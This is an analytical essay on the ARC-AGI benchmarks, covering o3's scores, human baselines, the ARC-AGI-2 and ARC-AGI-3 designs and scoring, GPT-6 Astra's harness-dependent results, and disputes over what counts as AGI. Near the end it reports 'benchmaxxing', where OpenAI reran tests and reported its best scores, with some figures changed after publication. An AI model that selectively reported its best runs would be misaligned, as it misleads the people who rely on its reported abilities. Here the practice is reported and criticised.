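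The human baseline is also uncertain. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has studied ARC for years, writes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that the often-repeated figure of about 85% for an average person came from parts of the training set, the easiest tasks. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study in which average people scored 64% on the public evaluation set.

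### The result of December 2024

GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Programs that researchers wrote for the puzzles did better, reaching about 34% by early 2024 and 55.5% in that year's competition.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by Chollet, gives the results at two settings that OpenAI chose. At one, o3 attempted each puzzle 6 times. At the other, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and used about 172 times as much computing. As Mitchell understood it, o3's most common answer then counted as its answer.

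| Task set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-Private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The 75.7% score was the official result because only that run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. With the extra computing, o3 failed about half as many puzzles on both sets and generated about 57 million tokens for each Semi-Private puzzle.

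The cost figures need some care because this version of o3 never had its own price. The first published figure for the 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting was $6,677, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated its costs using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. *ARC-AGI-2*, from that spring, estimates $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two settings. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which is the basis for most of the figures in the table. The $167 figure seems not to have been updated, since 111 million tokens at that price comes to about $22 per puzzle. The official run now has an estimated cost of $2,680, but at $200 per puzzle it would have cost $20,000, twice the limit. On any of these estimates, o3 cost more than people, whom ARC Prize had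 paid about $5 per puzzle.

Chollet thought older language models store millions of small programs learned from human text and respond to a prompt by fetching one and applying it, so they have nothing suitable for a new puzzle. He thought o3 instead assembled a new program for each puzzle, in plain language, by searching through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising. This was speculation, since OpenAI had revealed little about how o3 worked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought o3 could simply be one language model writing out its text in the usual way. Chollet argued more convincingly that nobody could have got this result by spending more on GPT-4, given how little the 10,000-fold scaling had achieved.

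OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set. It gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. A forum post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* objected that the other models on the leaderboard had not been trained this way, so their scores mean something different. It added that people at OpenAI, not o3, had decided on the training, so a system that needed the same help for every new skill would not be AGI. "Cheated" is too strong, because Chollet had published those tasks to teach solvers the format. But the training does weaken the comparison with GPT-4o's 5%, and it fits poorly with a test of how a system copes without preparation.

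### Whether o3 had reached human level

Bennett and Perrier (2025), in *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test*, reported that o3 had achieved "human-level results on a test designed to measure 'general intelligence'". They gave its score as 85%, "on par with the average human score". The actual score was 87.5%, and 85% was the threshold for the competition's grand prize. Their conclusions were more cautious than the title. They thought o3 seemed highly adaptable, but suggested that OpenAI might only have trained it to choose good chains of reasoning for this particular test, and that the underlying model might be hardly better than earlier ones. They wanted to wait for o3's release before judging.

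Whether 87.5% is "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. It is well below the two testers' scores of 97% and 98%. It is close to the old 85% estimate, but that came from easier tasks. The fairest comparison with average people is on the public evaluation set, where o3 scored 91.5% and they scored 64%, so Bennett and Perrier may have understated o3's performance. With only 100 tasks, the 87.5% score also has a margin of error of about six points either way. Mitchell thought that 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. They are plenty to show that o3 was far better than GPT-4o, but too few to show whether it was just above or just below an average person.

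The other half of the phrase, "a test designed to measure 'general intelligence'", is misleading for a different reason. By December 2024, according to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of programs from the competition could score 81% on the private tasks. Those programs only solved ARC puzzles, and nobody proposed that the ensemble was generally intelligent. So a score near the average person's doesn't establish AGI, even if a generally intelligent system would also get one.

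Chollet agreed. He called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never met, but said "I don't think o3 is AGI yet" because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In one that Willison describes, the solver draws lines between single blue squares and colours in blue any rectangle they cross. Willison could see the answer at once, but o3 missed it. Chollet said that ARC Prize had warned dozens of times that year, before the result, that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test" for AGI, despite the test's name.

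Mitchell worried about what the score measured. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need almost no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and little computing power. The o3 result only loosely met the first condition and did not meet the last. She first called the method "brute-force compute" but withdrew the phrase because a trained model was choosing which lines of reasoning to follow. Her main question was whether o3 had found general ideas or something narrower. She gave the example of a DeepMind neural network that played the video game *Breakout* superbly until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned which actions went with which arrangements of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. She wanted tests on altered versions of the puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings.

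Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* quotes Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who called the result "a very impressive leap". He thought nobody could judge how impressive it was without knowing how o3 worked and whether it had practised, and he wanted a public replication. His own standard for AGI was that a system should have all the functional components of human thought. He thought commercial systems lacked episodic memory (memory of particular events), planning, logical reasoning and, above all, the ability to monitor their own thinking. Even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-1 would not have met his standard, because it doesn't depend on puzzles.

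### The o3 that the public got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The same day, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He suggested asking the model lots of questions and then considering "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it, much as Bubeck had said of intelligence two years earlier. The next day, in a post quoted by New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". He conceded that people could trick it, usually with questions humans find simple, and said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

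Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentioned prominent sceptics. Cowen's question has some merit, because many people who now deny that o3 was AGI would have expected less of AGI ten years earlier. But it shows little about o3's ability to learn. People mostly ask chatbots about things somebody has written about, and they are impressed by the model's knowledge, which Chollet's puzzles don't test.

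The public o3 scored well below the preview on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days after the release, reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier.

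OpenAI confirmed that the o3 released in April was a different model from the December preview. It used less computing power per question and could take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some from the public web. Mitchell had wondered how well o3 would do without the ARC training, but the released model's score doesn't settle this, because so much else changed that nobody can say how much of the fall from 75.7% to 53% came from the lack of that training. People who cited the December score in April when making claims about AGI were citing a system they could not use.

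### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize had released a second version of the test in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. A typical rule in the first version makes a single change, such as "objects fall down". A puzzle in the second may combine several rules, or repeat a step whose result determines the next one. In one task, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. In another, the solver colours each shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes.

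ARC Prize also did the human testing that the first version had lacked. It tested 407 people in a conference room, in groups of up to 34, during 90-minute sessions, and paid a bonus of $5 for each correct solution. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The average participant solved 66% of the final tasks they tried. Neither occupation nor experience with mathematics or programming clearly predicted who did well, which supports the claim that the puzzles don't reward special knowledge.

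The released o3 scored 3.0% on the second version of the test at medium effort. Any score under 5% is probably noise, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. The winning program from the 2024 competition did no better, scoring 2.5% on the second version after 56% on the first. Chollet had guessed in December that even the expensive preview of o3 might score under 30% on the new test, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He was right that people would do much better than o3, but his estimates were too high for both, if average people are a fair guide to smart ones.

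The drop from 53% to 3% is good evidence against Cowen, since it shows a broad class of problems on which ordinary people did far better than o3. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, took a middle position. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but so unreliable elsewhere that it takes human expertise to find out where they work (quoted in Willison, 2025). That describes the scores well, but whether the low ones matter depends on the reader's definition of AGI, and under ARC Prize's definition they matter most.

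### Right answers from the wrong rules

Mitchell's group, in a paper by Beger and colleagues, later studied her question of whether models solve these puzzles with the intended ideas. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles that some of them had helped to create, with 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the answer grid and the rule in words. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples some other way, and those that were wrong.

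In the falling-squares puzzle, the rule "sort the numbers in each column from smallest to largest" fits both example pairs by accident, but it wrongly puts the 5 above the 9 in the test grid. A person looking at colours would not think of this rule, because colours have no numerical order. On a ConceptARC puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini similarly proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour code, and removing the first two.

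The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort, with the models free to write and run Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids, puzzle as digits | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, puzzle as image | Intended rule found, puzzle as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
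| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable |

o3 matched people on accuracy, but about a quarter of its correct answers came from something other than the idea the puzzle was testing. About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's grasp of these abstractions. When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understated it, because the models described the right rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid.

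The true size of the gap between 27% and 7% is unknown, because roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers were unclear or missing, and the team could not classify them. If all of those people had used an unintended rule, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is very unlikely, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people referred to shapes and objects far more often, while the models referred to cells, rows and values. A model may also not have used its stated rule to reach the answer, though the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

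The study tested the public o3 on puzzles outside ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt per puzzle and never at high effort. Early experiments by the same group suggested that models also relied too heavily on the usual digit code in both versions of ARC-AGI. About three-quarters of o3's correct answers in the study used the intended rule, which is a lot of abstraction for a system that critics had said showed none. But the study weakens the inference, made in many of the December headlines, that o3 reasons like a person because it scored like one.

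### Later models and very small ones

By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then put a harness around the same model and raised its score to 54%, at $31 per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified Poetiq's result in *ARC Prize 2025*. The harness uses a refinement loop, which improves a candidate solution step by step in response to feedback. ARC puzzles suit this method because a solver can check any rule against the example pairs before using it. Since then, the best models have come close to the maximum score on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

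Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems that are new to the solver. But they argue that, unlike human reasoning, it remains tied to knowledge. They say a reasoning model can master a field if its training data covers the field well and answers can be checked. ARC-AGI puzzles came to meet both conditions once the format was widespread in the training data, as Gemini 3's unprompted use of the colour code suggests. The idea would also explain the jaggedness Mollick describes, since models would perform best where the training data is dense. It is hard to test, however, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training data covers.

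Some very small programs have also done surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than the public o3 scored at low effort. Another neural network, with only 76,000 parameters, scored 20%. It starts from random values for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. This result is self-published, and public tasks are weaker evidence than hidden ones.

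None of these programs can hold a conversation or add up a bill, which suggests that the puzzles measure one skill within general intelligence rather than general intelligence as a whole. But the programs score well below the best language models, which can also do many other things. Chollet and colleagues would add that the small programs are far more efficient, and they think improving efficiency, unlike improving accuracy, still requires new scientific ideas.

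### Chollet's criterion for AGI

In the December 2024 post, Chollet also wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". Unlike a score on any one test, this criterion cannot become outdated, because a developer can train a model on ARC-AGI-1 but not on a puzzle that somebody will invent next year. Sceptics can show that AGI has not arrived by creating one good set of new puzzles, as ARC-AGI-2 showed for o3.

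The criterion works less well as a sign that AGI *has* arrived. Nobody can show that a kind of task is impossible to invent, only that people have tried and failed to invent one. "Easy" also needs a definition. ARC Prize says that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, meaning that at least two people solved each one, but the average participant failed a third of them. If a task can count as easy when most people struggle with it, the search for such tasks could continue long after models overtake the average person.

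The range of permitted tasks matters even more. Washing up is easy for regular humans, so if physical tasks count, no language model can qualify and the puzzles are unnecessary. If only tasks on a screen count, the images in Mitchell's study are still a problem, because o3 often knew the rule but could not read the grid. Chollet's wording suggests that this should disqualify it, though most people would not disqualify a person for bad eyesight. People also have systematic blind spots, such as optical illusions, and a machine could easily write tasks that are trivial for it but that people would have no hope of doing. A criterion that allows no exceptions is therefore stricter than any that people apply to each other, and a system could do nearly every job and still fail it because of one odd weakness.

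A graded version would avoid some of these problems. It would record how much work it takes to create a set of such tasks and how long the set stays hard, rather than whether such tasks are possible. One man created ARC-AGI-1, which stayed hard for five years. ARC-AGI-2 took more than three years and hundreds of paid testers to develop, and scores on it rose from 3% to 54% in its first year. Both trends favour the models, but they don't show where the line for AGI should be. A developer can also shorten the time a test stays hard by generating imitation puzzles and training a model on them, without making the model any more general.

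The first two versions also share a limit unrelated to difficulty, which is that the solver gets all the evidence at the start and only has to answer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes them as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". For the third version, the foundation replaced fixed grids with interactive environments.

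## GPT-6 Astra and the third ARC-AGI test

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026, and at first every leading language model scored below 1% on it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two main scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize, which built the test and ran it both times, declined to call Astra AGI.

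### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. A language model gets a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and includes directions for sending its moves.

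The player has to find the evidence as well as interpret it. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities this requires: exploring, working out how the game behaves, working out the goal, and planning the moves to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. In tu93, a maze game, the player has to find a way through while dealing with guards and moving patrols.

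ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make the tasks. Like the earlier puzzles, they rely only on core knowledge such as objects, simple geometry and basic physics. They contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The studio considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Software pressed buttons at random for up to a million moves to test whether luck could beat any level after the first.

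Of the test's 135 games, 25 are public, 55 form the Semi-Private set, and ARC Prize reserves 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so training on the public games should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-1. Astra's two main scores come from the Semi-Private set.

### What a score of 100% means

ARC Prize first tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people attempted each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

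The foundation summarises this by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Of 342 attempts, 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level score is

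S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Suppose that ten people try a level and five complete it, in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions (the numbers are invented). The baseline is 20. An AI that also takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An AI that finishes in 16 would score 156% without the cap, so it gets 115%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, where the score has already fallen to 4%. It squares the ratio because it thought half marks too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.)

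A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In the paper's example of a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%. A player who never finishes the fifth level can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

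The ten people in the invented example do worse under this rule than the phrase "100% solvable" suggests. The five who finished score 115%, 115%, 100%, 59% and 24%, and the other five score nothing, so the ten average 41%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 read the paper's graphs with help from Claude and estimated the average at between 40% and 80%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure for people, but the completion rates also suggest a low average. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game about as quickly as the typical person who finishes it, and few of the testers could have done that.

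momom2 called the contrast between "100%" for people and "<1%" for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen the measure to make the gap look large. One complaint is that the baseline is noisy. On the last level of a game that only two people finished, it is simply the slower of the two. Another is that squaring the ratio and favouring hard levels crush every score below human level towards zero, so that the scale is informative only near the top. Both complaints seem right. But a model that finished just the first level of each public game at human pace would have scored between 2% and 5% on it, so the results of March mean that the models could hardly play.

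ARC Prize first used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, with a cap of 100%. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize found that an unlucky early choice in one game could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves, and on 14 April it switched to the median and raised the cap. The change added about half a point to scores.

The rule counts moves in the game but not thinking, which may matter more than how it treats slow players. A model can reason for thousands of words before pressing a key and be scored like a person who pressed the same key at once. The human testers also earned their bonus for solving games, not for solving them in few moves. With a 20-minute limit per game, pressing a button to see what happens is often more sensible than working it out. ARC Prize would answer that action efficiency is meant to measure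 how much experience a player needs, which is what its definition of intelligence is about. Still, a model that uses fewer moves than people may partly be thinking longer to save moves, which the testers had no reason to do.

### What each harness keeps between moves

Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. ARC Prize's own, which it now calls the Standard harness, gives every company's model the same minimal interface. As OpenAI described it in July, and going by the prompt that ARC Prize published, a turn goes like this:

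1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, along with the record of earlier moves.
2. The model reasons in private and then writes a reply containing its next action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness plays the action and adds the reply to the record. It discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record holds only about 40 grids. In one game, Astra wrote notes as late as frame 708. By then the record no longer included the start of the game, so information from it remained available only if Astra had kept copying it into its notes.

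The Provider Adapter harness changes the last two steps by using the two settings behind Sol's tripled score. One returns the model's reasoning to it on the next turn, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, compaction, condenses a record that has grown too long instead of dropping the oldest part. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and says that they don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

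### Astra's scores

The table shows ARC Prize's results for Astra on the Semi-Private set. Reasoning effort sets how much the model thinks before it replies. Costs cover all 55 games and are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
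| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Even Astra's lower score was a record. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Six weeks later, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on the Standard harness. Counting the result with the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for AI for about five months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

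Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but mattered a lot with the Standard harness, although there Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its thoughts into the reply, where the harness keeps them. If "none" means no private reasoning, the adapter had nothing to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row must come mostly from compaction. This is a guess, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gave separate results for preserved reasoning and compaction.

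Astra at max effort, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, although people usually quote them alongside the 99.9% score. The baseline is the median of players who completed a level, so Astra outdid typical successful players but may not have beaten the best ones. The score can't settle this either because it is capped. Without the cap, a player who used 51.7% fewer actions on a level would earn more than 400%. momom2 had complained that the cap hides superhuman performance.

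ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in action efficiency, thinking that even a model able to solve the games might need far more exploration than a person. Instead it found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore probably comes less from wasted moves than from levels that Astra never finished.

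Records of its games show that Astra developed its own shorthand in the notes it carried forward, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the position of the control that turns an object. ARC Prize had seen other models do this but found Astra's notes more precise and compact. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In the game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes through the maze, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the work of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such help.

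Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus the $5 bonus. Since fewer than half of the attempts at the public games succeeded, each game solved by a person cost the foundation around $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost. The foundation also calculated that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents, and called this a closer comparison. That comparison isn't very close, because OpenAI's prices cover much more than electricity.

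### Which harness is fairer

The Standard harness is meant for comparing companies. It gives every model the same information in the same form, and nobody has tuned it for any one of them. ARC Prize also justifies the harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, because the model receives everything it needs and only has to decide what to write down.

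Before the launch, researchers built harnesses, software that helps a model play, around three public games. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained its designers' insight into certain games, which didn't transfer to others. In March, ARC Prize therefore said that its official leaderboard would not use any harnesses.

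OpenAI's adapter isn't that kind of harness. When the company published its own results for Sol in July, Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, weren't allowed, but general settings that any customer could use were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted "a potential parity issue" between companies, provided that they reported settings and costs clearly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. This is misleading, because ARC Prize has published its testing code and any developer can call the OpenAI features involved, though outsiders can't inspect the preserved reasoning.

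The best argument for the adapter is that the people who set the human baseline had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Nobody tested people who forgot their reasoning after each move and the beginning of the game after about 40 moves, and such people might do very badly without being any less intelligent. The Standard harness therefore gives a model a handicap that the baseline players didn't have, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for a comparison with people. A defender of the Standard harness can reply that a clever player who knew about the handicap would take excellent notes, and that Astra's notes, though precise, were not good enough on more than a third of the test.

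The Standard harness is better for comparing models, though its neutrality is disputed. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, Sol's 7.8% was too low, and part of Astra's apparent gain over Sol came from the change of harness. The 62.7% is at least comparable with the 7.8%, whereas the 99.9% is not. OpenAI's launch post set 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW admitted that it had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

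OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% from July on the easier public games, so it can't replace a score on the hidden ones or show that Sol beat Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the hidden games. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. These were presumably levels of the public games, since outsiders can't run the hidden ones. OpenAI's table has no score for Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the strongest Anthropic models of the time.

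### Figures that changed after launch

The draft launch post that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. OpenAI's published post and ARC Prize's table list a higher score, 99.9%, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports the published figure as 99.99%. OpenAI told Forlini that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments to a draft are normal.

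In ARC Prize's table, the draft figure matches the run at max effort and the published figure matches the run at high effort. OpenAI describes its scores in the post as "the maximum at any effort", so it seems to have replaced the score at the highest setting with the best score at any setting. Choosing the best of six runs favours lucky ones, and a higher score at high effort than at max looks like luck. The change hardly matters here, because 1.3 points is less than the value of one of the 55 games, and 98.6% would also have saturated the test.

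Other figures changed after OpenAI had published the post. It went up shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, and OpenAI soon withdrew it, for a reason that the company said it could not disclose but that had nothing to do with the figures. Forlini compared archived copies and found that five results had changed by the time it was back. Some then changed again:

| Test | Model | First version | Revised version | Later version |
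|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench (hacking) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
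| HealthBench Professional (health care) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford University, called the practice behind such changes "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that this takes little time and is "better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the version of the model, its settings, the harness and the grading usually keep changing until the last days before a launch. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what users would get.

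The later figures don't fit well with a plan to flatter Astra, because OpenAI undid the largest changes in Astra's favour. The remaining changes add 0.2 points to Astra's coding score and between one and two points to the health care scores of Anthropic's models. But for some hours after the launch, readers saw a hallucination rate half as high as the one OpenAI settled on. Reuel and Hardy's other criticism has lasted longer. They found "barely any details" about the hallucination test in Astra's system card, the document that should explain how OpenAI tested the model, and said the card "doesn't even include the number of test items". Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is noise. Chen suggested that companies should have to report what they changed in a test whenever they revise its result.

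The ARC-AGI-3 result is much less exposed to this criticism, because an outside body ran the test and published every setting, including the unflattering ones. (There was a small slip there too. According to TNW, Chollet gave the lower score as 66% in a post.)

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model that ARC Prize had ever tested and said it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize wrote in its report that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not claim that it was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

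The foundation gave two reasons. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and the games have a narrow format. The foundation describes the games as deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and closed-ended, meaning there is always a winning state to find. In real work, the same action often succeeds one day and fails the next, and often nobody can say exactly when the job is finished.

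ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can learn, so a system falls short if it can't learn one kind of game that people can, but a system that learns every game in the set may still lack other skills. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI could complain that the foundation has moved the line, because its study of human performance said "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If people's lead on these games was the proof, it seems fair to ask what follows when the lead disappears. The foundation's logic is sound, but the dataset could serve as proof only until a model passed the test.

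The foundation's own definition takes account of earlier practice, which gives another reason for caution. The foundation suspected that developers had trained models on imitations of its first two tests, and said in its paper that the official leaderboard would try to discount such gains. The report on Astra does not state how much the model had practised on similar games, and a model that had seen thousands would need few moves to recognise the next. Nobody has produced evidence that the Semi-Private games leaked, and the private games differ enough from the public ones that training on imitations might not help much. The 55 competition games would be a cleaner check, but ARC Prize shares them with very few partners.

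Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke harness that language models were not held back by reading the grid, since the same model could play well once it had a good strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that results depend on perception rather than planning. If that is right, a low score might partly reflect poor perception, as it did when Mitchell's group gave o3 puzzles as images. Astra's rise would then show better perception as well as better reasoning, and more of the gap that ARC Prize had called a gap in intelligence would have been due to perception.

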